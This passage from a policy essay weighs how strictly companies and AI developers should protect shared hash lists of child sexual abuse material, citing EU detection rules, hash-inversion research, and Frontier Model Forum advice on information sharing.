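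CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers are also negotiating permanent rules on abuse material, and that platforms may meanwhile keep scanning chats for it until 2028. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)209* shows that the Commission's 2022 proposal would create an EU Centre with "databases of indicators" and includes provisions on access, accuracy and security. The Centre would be a public version of the trusted body, but only for abuse material.

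### How strictly to handle fingerprints

The case for strict handling is that nobody can take back a stolen list, and attacks improve over time. Seven years after a study concluded that PhotoDNA hashes resisted classification, Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from them. A list that leaks today will be open to attack by methods developed in the 2030s, and the people in the pictures will bear the consequences, though they had no say in how the companies stored the fingerprints.

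Strict rules also harm people when they keep companies out of a scheme, because known material can circulate freely on those companies' services. That harm is happening now, whereas there is no known case of anyone rebuilding abuse images from a stolen hash list. The Frontier Model Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage, and that legal ambiguity makes this worse. It also advises against making participation trigger a duty to report to regulators, since companies would then share less. If a court decided that a PhotoDNA hash was itself an illegal image, most AI developers would have to delete the lists they use to clean their training data.

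Strict rules would burden small developers most. A large laboratory can pay for private matching and a compliance team, while a start-up may go without the list. This is a good reason to have a central body do the work, but a weak reason to send every developer a plain copy of the list.

Some precautions would slow sharing very little. The list's keeper can add a secret key to exact hashes, leave out labels that a recipient doesn't use, and send each company only the parts of the list that fit its service. For example, a developer that offers no image tools doesn't need hashes of intimate pictures. Stricter and slower measures, such as private matching, make most sense for pictures that people have reported themselves and that may never have circulated, and for short texts that contain personal details.
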